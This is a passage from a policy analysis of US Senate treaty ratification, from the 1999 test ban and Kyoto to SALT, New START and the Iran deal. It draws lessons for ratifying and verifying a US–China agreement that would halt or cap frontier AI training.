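General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Senate that the Chiefs supported ratification with the safeguards. The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories were more hesitant. They were responsible for "stockpile stewardship", a programme costing $4.5 billion a year that used computer simulations and laboratory experiments to keep old weapons reliable without exploding any.

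In *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban*, his testimony as director of the Livermore laboratory, Tarter (1999) gave the programme an "excellent chance" of success but added: "It is not a sure thing." He expected the necessary tools to take about a decade and complained that the programme had received less money each year than it requested. When Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, pressed the laboratory directors, they said they supported the treaty if the Senate adopted the safeguards and paid for the programme in full. They issued a joint statement the next day to make that clearer, but it didn't help much. According to the Congressional Record, one senator told his colleagues that the directors had come on board only "after a good deal of insistence" and pointed out that they worked for the executive branch.

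Small tests were also a problem for the treaty's supporters, because they might go undetected. A *Washington Post* story, summarised by the American Institute of Physics, reported that the CIA could not monitor low-level Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance. Senior congressional officials had known this before Lott scheduled the vote. Paul Robinson, who directed the Sandia laboratory, testified that very small tests could be useful for some weapon designs and would probably stay undetectable. Defense Secretary William Cohen and the generals replied that tests too small to detect were also too small to matter militarily. The hearing record published by the U.S. Senate (2000) includes letters against the treaty from six former defense secretaries and Henry Kissinger.

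Clinton's allies realised within days that they would lose and tried to postpone the vote. Lott would agree only if Clinton asked for the delay and promised not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. Clinton made the request in writing but refused to make the promise. On 12 October, 62 senators, including 24 Republicans, signed a letter asking for a delay until the next Congress. Lott and Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, came close to a deal under which Daschle would promise no vote before 2001 except in "extraordinary circumstances".

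But the Senate had set the date by unanimous consent, so any one senator could block a change made the same way. Helms, Kyl and three other conservatives told Lott they would object. Helms had already accused the Democrats of trying "to dictate the terms of their own surrender", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Willing to Delay Vote on Test Ban Treaty*.

The Democrats could still have kept the treaty off the floor on a procedural vote, which needed only a simple majority, but Lott treated that vote as a test of party loyalty. Every Republican voted with him, including the four who then voted for the treaty. Although a clear majority of senators wanted to avoid a vote on the treaty, five senators and a party leader were enough to force one.

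The rules could produce the same result for an AI treaty, even though Democrats will control the committees from January and a Republican chairman won't be able to hold up a treaty as Helms did. Chuck Schumer, who voted for the test ban in his first year in the Senate, will set the schedule. The risk for him is closer to Dorgan's mistake of pressing for a vote because the public supports the treaty, before anyone has counted the Republican votes.

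### Which objections have since been answered

The claim that American weapons would become unreliable without test explosions has largely not held up. Kimball cites a study by the three laboratories of about 830 defects found in American weapons between 1958 and 1993. Test explosions revealed less than 1 percent of them, because technicians usually found faults by taking weapons apart. The United States last tested a weapon in September 1992. The more than three decades since then provide better evidence about the weapons' reliability than the directors could offer in 1999, though they can't prove that every weapon would work.

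The answer on detection is less complete. In 2006 the treaty's monitoring network, then unfinished, picked up North Korea's first test, which yielded less than one kiloton. Much smaller tests are still in dispute. In February 2026 the State Department accused China of carrying out a secret test in June 2020, and the head of the organisation that runs the network replied that it had detected nothing consistent with one.

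Better verification has helped treaties win Senate approval before. Two 1970s treaties capping underground nuclear explosions at 150 kilotons went unratified for years. The United States insisted on renegotiating their verification rules, and the Senate approved both 98 to 0 in September 1990. The Cold War was ending by then, which probably also helped.

Schlesinger's objection to a permanent ban still has no answer, because nobody can know what weapons the country will need in fifty years. Dodge (2026) makes a newer argument against the ban in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a paper for a think tank that favours strong nuclear forces. She argues that Washington has kept to the terms of a treaty it rejected while its adversaries continued active testing programmes, and she considers it a fallacy that rivals copy American restraint.

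Her evidence is stronger against restraint by one country than against a treaty with inspectors. The treaty the Senate rejected would have let the United States request an inspection of a suspicious Chinese site. A yes vote alone would not have started those inspections, because the treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and China is among those that have not.

### The climate vote of 1997 and rivals who escape limits

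Helms had good reason to expect that the Kyoto Protocol would fail. In July 1997, during the negotiations, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. The resolution, which had no legal force, advised Clinton not to sign any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting specific commitments for developing countries in the same period. Its preamble listed China among the countries that would be exempt. The finished protocol set no such commitments for developing countries. Clinton's government signed it in 1998, but he never sent it to the Senate.

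American opponents of AI regulation make a similar argument when they warn that rules at home would help China. A halt that bound both countries would meet Byrd and Hagel's first condition on paper, since Chinese laboratories would have to stop when American ones did. This is an advantage over a domestic law such as the Sanders–Casar bill.

The second condition would be much harder to meet. Some of the country's most valuable companies depend on the expectation of better models, so opponents could argue that a halt would seriously harm the economy even if China suffered as much. Supporters would have to weigh that loss against the damage an uncontrolled system could do, and each senator's judgment would depend on how likely they think such a system is.

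A rival can also cheat on a treaty that legally binds it. The Senate rejected the test ban in 1999 even though it applied to Russia and China on the same terms as the United States. Robinson told the Senate that the United States would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" if it obeyed strictly while others ran tests too small to detect. With AI, American journalists, courts and employees would expose a company that cheated, and senators know that China has fewer of these checks. Equal terms would therefore answer the complaint that China is exempt, but opponents would complain instead that China will cheat.

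Byrd and Hagel's votes suggest that equal terms may not be enough to win a senator's support. They had demanded that rivals accept limits too, but two years later Hagel voted against the test ban and Byrd answered "present". Both had complained about the rushed procedure, so their votes don't prove that they rejected the treaty's terms.

The resolution did help in one way, by showing American negotiators, before the talks ended, what the Senate would refuse. In a similar resolution on AI, senators could set out the checks they would expect on Chinese data centres, which would give negotiators a credible reason to insist on those checks in Beijing.

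### Does a treaty need the Pentagon and the spies?

In 1999, the treaty fell 19 votes short in the Senate even though the Joint Chiefs and the defense secretary supported it. People usually cite this vote as proof that military endorsement is not enough. But the CIA doubted that it could detect small tests, and the laboratory directors hedged, so one could argue that a full set of endorsements, like the one Kennedy had, would have been enough.

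The timing weakens that reply, because Kyl had the votes to block the treaty three weeks before the directors testified. Their doubts gave senators a way to justify a position many had already taken. In 1997, under similar conditions, the same Senate approved a ban on chemical weapons by 74 votes to 26, with Clinton in the White House and Helms chairing the committee. Bower (2008), in *An Invitation to Struggle*, compares the two treaties and concludes that success depends on a Senate coalition, built by a president who leads consistently and a senator willing to champion the deal. Clinton's officials had negotiated more than twenty conditions on the chemical ban with Republicans, and Lott voted for it.

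It is harder to test whether a treaty needs the military's endorsement, because presidents tend not to submit treaties that the military opposes. Kennedy gave up the full ban without a vote. According to Miller, Richard Nixon did not pursue a ban on missiles with several warheads, partly because winning over the Pentagon seemed to require too much. These cases show that presidents believed they needed the military's support, not that the Senate would have refused without it. But a president who expects the Senate to refuse will hold back, which limits treaties in much the same way as a refusal.

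An endorsement is also more persuasive when the endorser could plausibly have refused. The Joint Chiefs had at first opposed the 1963 test ban, and senators could see what they had demanded in return for their support. In 1999 the treaty's opponents could describe the laboratory directors as employees doing what the president wanted.

Public support doesn't seem to explain the difference, since most Americans favoured both treaties. Bower argues that senators risk little by voting against a popular treaty, because arms control is technical and matters little to most voters. AI affects more people directly, and it was an issue in the 2026 election in a way that nuclear testing was not in 2000. But voters' anger about AI was mostly over local costs such as electric bills, so it is uncertain how many would punish a senator for opposing a treaty with China.

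### Who could vouch for AI limits

The officials who would fill the roles Taylor and McCone had in 1963 have mostly promoted faster AI development in 2025 and 2026. In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not reliably do what people intend.

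The next month he declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain because the company would not let the armed forces use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. A defense secretary who fought that hard over two restrictions on use would probably resist a treaty that prevented the next generation of models from being built.

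But the Chiefs of 1963 also began by calling the treaty a military disadvantage, and the four safeguards suggest what a similar bargain might contain. Since a halt would still allow narrow systems, a president could promise the Pentagon more money for software that guides drones or intercepts missiles, as the first safeguard promised continued underground tests. The president could also fund jobs for AI researchers in safety and defence, as the second did for weapons scientists, and improve intelligence on Chinese data centres, as the fourth did for monitoring nuclear tests.

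Staying ready to restart AI training would be dangerous. The United States could keep its largest data centres staffed and its training plans up to date in case China cheated, and China would want to do the same. Each country might then be only months from a more capable model, and each would have reason to suspect the other of preparing to leave the agreement. Readiness to resume atmospheric nuclear tests caused less trouble because one more test by either side would have changed little.

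The natural witness on intelligence is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In their public threat assessment of March 2025, the agencies said that China has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. A hawk would cite that as a reason to keep racing, although it could equally support a deal that stopped China from achieving that goal. If Clayton vouched for a treaty, he could reassure Republicans who had followed Trump on China. A Democratic president's intelligence chief who gave the same testimony would face the suspicion that the laboratory directors faced in 1999.

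The heads of the AI companies are the closest match to the laboratory directors, since they know best what the technology can do. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have both called for a slower pace, which is more than the weapons scientists volunteered. But neither has endorsed a halt, which would lose their companies money, so a statement from either that a halt was safe and necessary would be unusually persuasive. The Commerce Department's testers at CAISI, who have no such financial stake, could tell senators how dangerous a model is but not whether China was hiding one.

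Legislators can vouch for a deal too. Tom Cotton chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee in the outgoing Congress and wrote the Chip Security Act. If he said that Chinese cheating would be visible, few Republicans could call him naive, though nothing in his record suggests that he would say so. Kyl's success with Schlesinger and the other former officials also suggests that a president should approach retired defense secretaries and generals before the deal's opponents do.

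### What an intelligence chief could see

By Kimball's standard, verification is good enough if a potential cheat thinks the risk of getting caught outweighs the gain, and if the other side can catch violations large enough to matter. A witness before the Senate therefore does not have to promise that every violation would be detected. The Senate approved Kennedy's treaty on those terms, even though the Joint Chiefs had listed several tests that the Soviets might hide.

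How easily outsiders can detect an AI training run depends heavily on its size. The 750 H100 chips that could reach the Sanders–Casar threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about five months would draw roughly one megawatt, assuming about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling. An ordinary commercial building can hide that load. A run a hundred times larger in the same time would need about 75,000 chips and 100 megawatts, as much electricity as some 80,000 American homes use. Satellites can find a building like that by its cooling equipment and power lines, but their images can't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

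| Limit | What outsiders could see | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No public release of models above a set capability | The release itself, since anyone could test the model | Models that a laboratory or an army keeps to itself |
| No training runs above 10²⁷ operations | Very large data centres and their power supply | The purpose of the computing, or a run split among several sites |
| No training runs above 10²⁵ operations | Very little | Most violations |
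| Human control of nuclear launch decisions | Nothing reliable | Any change in the software |

An intelligence chief could honestly say that the US can verify compliance with the ban on public releases and, with some help from informants and intercepted messages, probably with the cap on very large training runs. Verifying a full halt would require chip records and inspectors inside data centres, which is why draft agreements to stop AI development contain detailed verification rules. In terms of verification, a full halt is closer to the underground tests that Kennedy left out of the 1963 treaty than to the atmospheric tests it banned.

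A president could copy Kennedy and limit only the largest runs. The treaty would be easier to verify and pass, but companies would put their effort into getting more from smaller runs, just as the weapons laboratories moved their tests underground. A country that cheats with small nuclear tests learns little about large weapons, as Kimball notes, but AI researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A limit that caught every dangerous run in 2027 might miss some by 2029. The two governments would have to lower it regularly, and each reduction would bring it closer to the size of runs that satellites can't detect.

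## From SALT to New START: what arms limits cost hawks and doves

Kennedy agreed to four safeguards to win support for the 1963 test ban. In 1972 Richard Nixon got two agreements limiting nuclear weapons through a Democratic Senate with almost no concessions, and each passed 88 to 2. Nixon had built his career on opposing communism, and earlier that year he had visited Communist China. His visit gave rise to the saying "only Nixon could go to China", meaning that a hawk can make peace with an enemy when voters and senators would accuse a dove of weakness for doing the same.

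Democratic presidents have also won Senate approval for arms treaties, so a Democrat who wanted limits on AI would not necessarily have to wait for a Republican president to propose them. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue that a dovish president can get the same kind of treaty approved as a hawk, but needs to offer extra side payments, called the *ratification premium*.

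Kreps and colleagues list fifteen arms agreements with Moscow since 1963. Republican presidents signed nine, and all nine passed the Senate with at least 87 votes. Democrats signed six, of which four passed, with between 71 and 88 votes. The difference in approval rates is too small to mean much with so few cases. Vote totals also can't show what a president gave away to get them, so Kreps and colleagues built a model of the bargaining and tested it on four of the agreements.

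### Why senators discount a dove's word

The model has three Americans: the president, an expert senator who may endorse the treaty, and the *pivotal senator*, whose vote decides whether it passes. The president and the expert know whether the rival will keep the agreement, but the pivotal senator does not.

All three want resources to spend at home and influence abroad. If the United States devotes a share m_D of its resources to its forces and the rival devotes m_F, each American's satisfaction is

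(1 − m_D) + g · m_D / (m_D + m_F)

The first part is what remains for everything other than defence. The fraction is the American share of the two countries' combined military effort, which represents how much of the disputed influence the United States gets. The number g is how much a person values that influence, so hawks have a high g and doves a low one. In an appendix, Kreps and colleagues derive each person's preferred military share, which is √(g · m_F) − m_F.

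Suppose the rival spends 10 percent of its resources on arms, so m_F is 0.10. A hawkish president with a g of 0.9 would want the United States to spend 20 percent. A dovish one with a g of 0.4, the model's lower limit, would want 10 percent. If the country now spends 15 percent, the hawk wants to raise spending and the dove wants to cut it, whatever the rival does.

Now give them a treaty under which the United States goes down from 0.15 to 0.10 and the rival from 0.10 to 0.05. A rival that cheats stays at 0.10. The formula gives these results:

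| President | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (g = 0.9) | 1.39 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Dove (g = 0.4) | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.10 |

The hawk gains from a treaty if the rival complies and loses if it cheats, so he signs only if he knows the rival will comply. His signature is therefore good evidence that the treaty is safe. The dove's signature is no evidence of this, because he wanted to cut arms anyway and does better with the treaty whether or not the rival complies.

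A pivotal senator who shares the hawk's values would have to judge the dove's treaty for herself. She should vote for it only if she thinks the rival is at least 27 percent likely to comply. If the treaty instead took the United States down to 0.07, that threshold would rise to 58 percent, and the dove would still gain slightly from signing it even if the rival was going to break it. A dove therefore has more need of someone else to vouch for a treaty when its cuts are deeper.

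Not every hawk has this advantage. The rival also demands some minimum cut from the United States, and a president with a high enough g would refuse to make it. He would therefore never sign a treaty, even though senators would believe him if he did.

### How a paid endorsement can still persuade

A dovish president can seek the endorsement of a senator who specialises in defence and knows whether the rival will comply. These senators tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, and some belong to the other party and would like to see the president fail. They can ask for something in return for their endorsement.

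In the model, other senators can trust an endorsement they know the president has paid for, because the size of the payment is informative. Suppose the expert has a g of 0.9 and would also get a partisan benefit worth 0.15 from the treaty's defeat. Without the treaty, he gets 1.39 plus 0.15, or 1.54. If the rival will comply, the treaty gives the expert 1.50, so a payment of 0.04 is enough. If the rival will cheat, the treaty gives the expert only 1.35, and he would want 0.19. A colleague who sees him accept the smaller payment can conclude that the treaty is safe.

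Real senators can't measure a reward's value that exactly, and an ambitious senator might endorse a bad treaty for a modest reward. The reasoning holds up better if the expert is known to care a great deal about security. That also limits what a president can offer. Kreps and colleagues point out that a favour unrelated to defence would look unseemly and weaken the expert's claim that the treaty is safe. Presidents usually offer more military effort in areas the treaty doesn't limit, which makes up for some of what it cuts.

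A dove who doesn't want to pay for the expert's endorsement can either propose cuts small enough for the expert to endorse anyway, or send the Senate a treaty with deeper cuts without an endorsement and risk losing the vote.

### Nixon and Carter

Nixon's agreements came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks with the Soviet Union, known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two missile defense sites, and the Interim Agreement limited the building of new long-range missiles for five years. Nixon submitted the Interim Agreement to both houses of Congress instead of using the treaty procedure, and the House passed it by 329 votes to 7. The Interim Agreement is therefore a precedent for using a congressional-executive agreement in arms control.

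To win support for SALT I, Nixon agreed to spend more on the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber after the Joint Chiefs and his defence secretary asked for new weapons at the last minute. But he had already requested more money for Trident, and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later wrote that the administration was "determined to do anyway" what it had promised. Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state and the Senate's most influential hawk, settled for an amendment requiring equal limits in the next agreement. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, expected trouble from the Republican right but thought those senators had "nowhere else to go".

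Jimmy Carter had a much harder time with the next agreement, SALT II. He had promised in his inaugural address to move towards eliminating nuclear weapons, and he had cancelled the B-1 bomber, so when he signed SALT II in June 1979, opponents could present it as one more concession. After the 1978 midterms, Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, calculated that he would have to win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators.

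Carter's staff first courted Jackson, who compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. They then tried Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, who was planning to run for president and opposed the treaty. That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom many senators followed on military matters. In July he announced that he would support the treaty in return for a larger defence budget. He and two colleagues asked for increases of at least 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, rather than the 3 percent Carter had proposed. Carter resisted, partly because high inflation made the spending awkward and partly because three senators on the left warned him against building up weapons the treaty did not cover. On 12 December he announced an increase of about 4 percent.

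Nunn was still not fully satisfied, and events made his support harder to get. In August, a dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba had delayed the hearings and raised doubts about American intelligence. In November, Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of December, and Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate.

Kreps and colleagues see this as a near success. In their model, the premium rises when senators become less sure of the rival, and by January no increase in defence spending would have been enough. They cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who thinks the treaty would have passed if the Senate had voted in the second half of August. Nobody can check that, since Nunn had not yet got his spending increase in August and Baker and Jackson were both opposed. Still, a dove had to negotiate the size of the payment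 with a senator whose vote would bring others, which Nixon never had to do.

### Bush and Obama

The second pair is a closer match. George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed on the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, or Moscow Treaty, after five months of talks in 2002. Each country would cut its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 within ten years. The treaty had no inspections and relied on those of an older treaty. Senator John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it "flimsy", but his attempt to add compliance checks failed 50 to 45. The Senate then approved the treaty in March 2003 by 95 to 0 (Kreps and colleagues' table has 94). Bush made almost no concessions to win approval. Democrats who wanted deeper cuts preferred his treaty to no treaty.

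Barack Obama's New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads. It counted each bomber as a single warhead, so its cuts were arguably smaller than Bush's. Unlike the Moscow Treaty, it had a new system of inspections. Obama's officials expected an easy vote. But Obama had spoken of a world without nuclear weapons, and Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, argued that someone with that philosophy could not negotiate effectively. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia in Obama's White House, told Kreps that Bush could have asked legislators to trust him, but that they didn't trust Obama to have got the best deal he could.

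Obama needed at least nine Republican votes for New START, and the party deferred to Jon Kyl, the Arizona senator who had organised the defeat of the test ban in 1999. The administration contacted Kyl at least thirty times. When it submitted the treaty in May 2010, it promised $80 billion to modernise American nuclear weapons. After Republicans gained seats in the November midterms, it added $4.1 billion, bringing the total to $85 billion over ten years, according to Kreps and colleagues. Kyl backed out anyway. The administration kept the offer open and persuaded another Republican, Bob Corker of Tennessee, to endorse the treaty. Former Republican secretaries of state and a senior general also publicly supported it. On 22 December the Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, with about a third of voting Republicans in favour.

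The comparison between Bush and Obama is imperfect because they faced different conditions as well as having different reputations. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, so senators had more reason to distrust it in 2010. Republicans also faced an election that autumn and had reason to deny Obama a success. Kreps and colleagues accept that nobody can tell from votes alone whether a senator's opposition is partisan or sincerely hawkish, since the two motives affect votes in the same way. The difference hardly matters to a president seeking votes, because both motives make them harder to win.

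New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty has replaced it. The weapons programmes that Obama promised to fund have outlasted it. A president who funds new military programmes to win support for an AI agreement should expect them to outlast it too, since they would still have contractors and supporters in Congress if the agreement collapsed.

### What voters make of hawks and doves

Senators also think about voters, whom the model leaves out. In December 2010, just before the New START vote, 83 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they had heard little or nothing about the treaty. Few of them would have held the vote against their senator. Voters pay more attention to AI, so their reactions could matter more.

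Mattes and Weeks (2018) tested those reactions with a survey experiment on 1,200 Americans in the spring of 2017. Everyone read about a fictional President Richards in 2027, when relations with China were tense and the two countries were competing in the Arctic. Richards was known as a hawk in some versions and a dove in others, and his party also varied. In half the versions he withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises, and in the other half he changed nothing. Respondents said whether they approved of him, learned how China had reacted, and then answered again.

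Conciliation was unpopular in every version. It raised disapproval of a dove by 35 percentage points and of a hawk by only 12. If China took advantage, respondents punished both presidents, but the dove more. If China responded with friendship, they rewarded the hawk but still punished the dove. Respondents were more confident that the hawk's policy was in the national interest, and they saw a hawk who made peace as a moderate. The full study, *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), also concluded that hawks are better placed at home to start a reconciliation.

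Those results are discouraging for a Democrat planning talks with Beijing, but the fictional Richards made a concession before China had promised anything. A halt would require as much of China as of the United States and would include inspections. A president would probably lose less support over it than over a one-sided withdrawal, though the gap between hawks and doves might remain.

The gap also gives hawks and doves different incentives. Kenneth Schultz, who helped develop the ratification model, argued in a 2005 article that diplomacy moves a hawkish party towards the centre, where it can pick up voters. A dovish party has the opposite incentive, to look tough, which may help explain Biden's tariffs and chip controls. Any reward for moderation by Trump would go to the next Republican nominee, who might not want it.

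### How rivals respond to hawks

A hawkish reputation that helps a president win support for a deal at home can make the other side less willing to reciprocate. Survey experiments in 2021 reversed the roles and asked Americans how to respond to a Russian leader who closed one of his military bases in the Arctic. When the United States was the stronger power in the Arctic, about 30 percent wanted to close American bases in return if the Russian leader was known as a hawk, and about 46 percent if he was known as a dove. Respondents suspected that the hawk wasn't sincere. Closing five of Russia's seven bases instead of one did not significantly narrow the difference. When Russia was the stronger power and would remain so, fewer than one in five wanted to reciprocate, and the leader's reputation made almost no difference.

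The last result may be the most relevant to AI, because China is behind and a halt would freeze the American lead. If people in Beijing reason as these Americans did, an American president's sincerity might not be enough to persuade them, and China might want a way to catch up, at least in the chips and systems that a halt would still allow.

*To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) explains why rivals make peace with hawks. A dictator negotiating with a democracy wants a partner who can get the agreement accepted at home. Mao Zedong told Nixon that he preferred right-wing leaders for this reason. After Ronald Reagan's death, Mikhail Gorbachev wrote that Reagan's most important quality was having the trust of the American people. In a dictatorship, where the leader does not need to convince voters, a dove has more freedom to pursue peace and makes a more willing partner. Goldfien therefore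 expects the best results from a hawk in the democracy and a dove in the dictatorship, as with Reagan and Gorbachev, or Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt in the 1970s.

Both of Goldfien's cases ended in agreement, so they can't show how often the same pairing fails. Mao was hardly a dove, yet he and Nixon still reached an understanding. If Goldfien is right, though, American politics is only part of the problem. Xi does not have to win an election, but his military pressure on Taiwan makes it hard to call him a dove, even if his views on AI are more conciliatory than the rest of his foreign policy.

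Doves may also get better terms. Clare (2014) found in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* that rivals concede more to a dovish government that faces a hawkish opposition, because they would prefer not to deal with the hawks later. By that logic, Beijing might accept stricter inspections from a Democratic president in 2029 than from a Republican, to keep the Republicans out of office. Better terms could replace part of the premium. But as Kreps and colleagues note, an endorser who has won something in the treaty can still ask for more before the vote, so the president would probably have to make concessions at both stages.

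### Is Trump a hawk on China?

Before Trump met Kim Jong Un of North Korea in 2018, scholars disagreed about whether he had a hawk's advantage in selling a peace deal at home. Mattes and Weeks thought his threats of "fire and fury" would help him, while Kreps, Saunders and Schultz were doubtful. The talks produced no treaty for the Senate to vote on, so they didn't settle the question.

Under the model, senators could judge Trump more precisely on AI by asking whether he would sign an agreement with China even if he knew China would cheat. It looks like he would not. Dropping the AI race would lose him so much support among his donors and allies that his signature would suggest he had seen something alarming.

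His assurances are less credible on China. After the H200 sales and his help for Nvidia's chief executive, a senator could reasonably suspect that he would overlook weak inspections to get a historic deal or a trade concession that came with it. Some Republicans have already broken with him over Nvidia, so they now have an alternative to following him.

Unlike Nixon or Bush, Trump would therefore probably need an endorser, but only to vouch that China's compliance could be checked. Senators would already believe that he disliked the limits. The easiest endorsements to get would come from Republicans he has already appointed. Marco Rubio was a leading critic of Beijing in the Senate before he became secretary of state, and the Republicans most worried about China know his record.

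This time Democrats would have the partisan motive to vote no. Bush's experience suggests that many would still vote yes, since senators who want limits on AI would probably prefer a Republican's modest agreement to none. But a president who has been threatening to veto their bills could not count on those votes, and Democrats might ask for concessions of their own, such as a domestic law on AI safety.

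### What a president could offer in exchange for limits on AI

The side payments of 1979 and 2010 worked, as far as they did, because the treaties covered only one kind of weapon. The Senate could cut missiles and add bombers, or cut warheads and rebuild the factories that made them. Moscow doesn't seem to have objected to either increase. An AI halt leaves less to offer in exchange.

The most basic difference is that general AI may not be just one weapon among many. A senator who believes that superintelligence would decide every future war would see ships and drones as useless against a country that had it, and so would not accept more of them as compensation for giving it up. Extra military spending might win over a senator who expects AI to be merely useful, but that senator is also the least likely to see why a halt is necessary. The president would need to persuade the first senator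 with inspections and the second with military spending.

Some payments would also undermine the agreement. More money for narrow military AI would be a natural offer to the Pentagon. But the computers that train missile-guidance software can also train a general model, and Beijing would see a large new military data centre closed to foreign inspectors as a place to cheat. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that the rival in their model cannot anticipate the payments and walk away if those payments make its own cuts unsafe. That simplification seems to have been harmless for nuclear arms, but the rival's reaction could be the main difficulty for AI.

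Chip controls raise a similar problem. Many of the senators who would have to endorse an agreement care most about keeping advanced chips out of China, so a promise to make the controls permanent would be a natural way to win their support. A Democratic president could make that promise with little opposition from the party, which broadly supports the controls. But Beijing has asked for relief from them, so the promise could make the agreement unacceptable to China. Spending on submarines or missile defence would damage the talks less, though Beijing would dislike that too.

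The AI industry would also want payments. Few interest groups lobby on nuclear arms, and Kreps and colleagues expect their argument to apply less well to issues such as trade, where organised groups inform Congress and seek benefits for themselves. AI resembles trade in this respect. Compensating Nvidia and the laboratories might reduce their opposition, but a senator who endorsed a treaty after his state's companies had received money could hardly reassure his colleagues about Chinese cheating.

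Finally, a president can't offer a partial halt. In the model, a dove who finds the premium too high reduces the cuts until a hawk will accept them. A president could adjust a cap on the size of training runs in the same way, so a cap is closer to SALT than a halt would be.

### What it would cost a Democratic president

A Democrat who wanted a halt would face the credibility problem most clearly. In the nuclear case, doves wanted to spend less on arms whatever Moscow did. The AI equivalent is a president so worried about losing control of the technology that he would stop American companies even if China carried on. That position can be reasonable, because an uncontrolled American system is dangerous whether or not a Chinese one exists, and supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill hold a similar view. But a president who held it would gain from signing even a treaty that China was going to break,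 so a sceptical senator could infer nothing about Chinese compliance from his signature.

Such a president would need an endorser whom nobody could suspect of wanting to stop anyway. James Lankford, who already favours a dialogue with Beijing, might play Corker's part and ask for fairly little in return. Jim Banks, who championed the GAIN AI Act, would bring more votes because his colleagues could hardly call him soft on China. But he would also be more likely than Lankford to do what Kyl did, increasing his demands for months and then voting no. Among Democrats, Richard Blumenthal, like Nunn, distrusts the rival but might support the deal if his conditions were met. His support would help hold the party together, but he would be unlikely to bring the Republican votes that a treaty needs.

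The earlier payments give a rough idea of the sums. Nunn asked Carter for one to two percentage points of extra growth in the defence budget. With a budget of around a trillion dollars, one point is worth about $10 billion in the first year and more each year after. Obama's $85 billion averaged $8.5 billion a year. A halt would almost certainly cost more than either, because it would restrict something hawks value more than a few hundred warheads and because the parties are further apart now. In the model, polarisation makes more presidents look like doves to the pivotal senator, increases the payment each must make, and reduces the arms cuts they can get.

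A Democratic president would have trouble explaining spending on that scale, though hawks would easily accept it. Carter's critics on the left objected to accepting new weapons in exchange for arms control, and Obama's critics on the left accused him of failing to deliver on disarmament. A Democrat elected in 2028 on the cost of living would have to tell the party's voters that stopping AI required a larger Pentagon budget. Kreps and colleagues expect presidents in this position to look for ways around the ratification vote, such as executive agreements.

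## The Iran nuclear deal: an agreement without a Senate treaty vote

Barack Obama promised $85 billion in weapons spending to get New START through the Senate. Five years later he reached a nuclear deal with Iran without asking the Senate for a treaty vote. On 14 July 2015 Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China finished the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran would limit its uranium enrichment and admit inspectors, and the others would lift sanctions tied to its nuclear programme. The deal was a political commitment that nobody signed, and the State Department later told Congress that it was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement.

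Secretary of State John Kerry told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the administration had avoided a treaty because getting one through the Senate had become physically impossible. Republicans held 54 seats, so a treaty would have needed at least 21 Republican votes. Obama also didn't need new powers to keep the American side of the deal. He could deliver most of what Iran wanted by signing waivers that Congress had allowed in its sanctions laws. The deal put off the permanent repeal of those laws, which only Congress could grant, for about eight years.

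### What 47 senators told Tehran

On 9 March 2015, four months before the deal, 47 Republican senators published an open letter to Iran's leaders. Tom Cotton, who had been a senator for two months, organised it, and his office's *Cotton and 46 Fellow Senators to Send Open Letter* has the full text. The senators said they would treat any deal that Congress had not approved as only an executive agreement between Obama and Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, which a later president could cancel "with the stroke of a pen". They added that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of them would stay well beyond that, "perhaps decades".

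Obama accused the senators of making "common cause with the hardliners in Iran", according to the Belfer Center's *Senators sign "open letter" to Iranian leaders*. The legal commentary *47 US Senators Send Iran's Leader an Unnecessary(?) Primer* (Opinio Juris, 2015) called their account of American law accurate but said the letter might intrude on the president's role. It also suggested that the senators had conceded more than they meant to, since warning that the next president could revoke the deal implies that Obama could make it.

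Seven Republicans did not sign the letter, according to The Iran Primer's *GOP Letter and Responses*. Even if all seven and every Democrat had voted for a treaty, it would have had only 53 votes.

In Putnam's account, a negotiator gains by telling the other side that the legislature is hard to please. This letter instead warned Iran that better terms might not make the deal last. A government that believes this has good reason to keep its concessions reversible. Iran stored many of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, rather than destroying them, and China could treat its data centres the same way. The signers included Ted Cruz, James Lankford, Tim Scott and Marco Rubio, so Chinese diplomats would already know how several of the people judging an AI deal view agreements made without Congress.

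### How the review act worked

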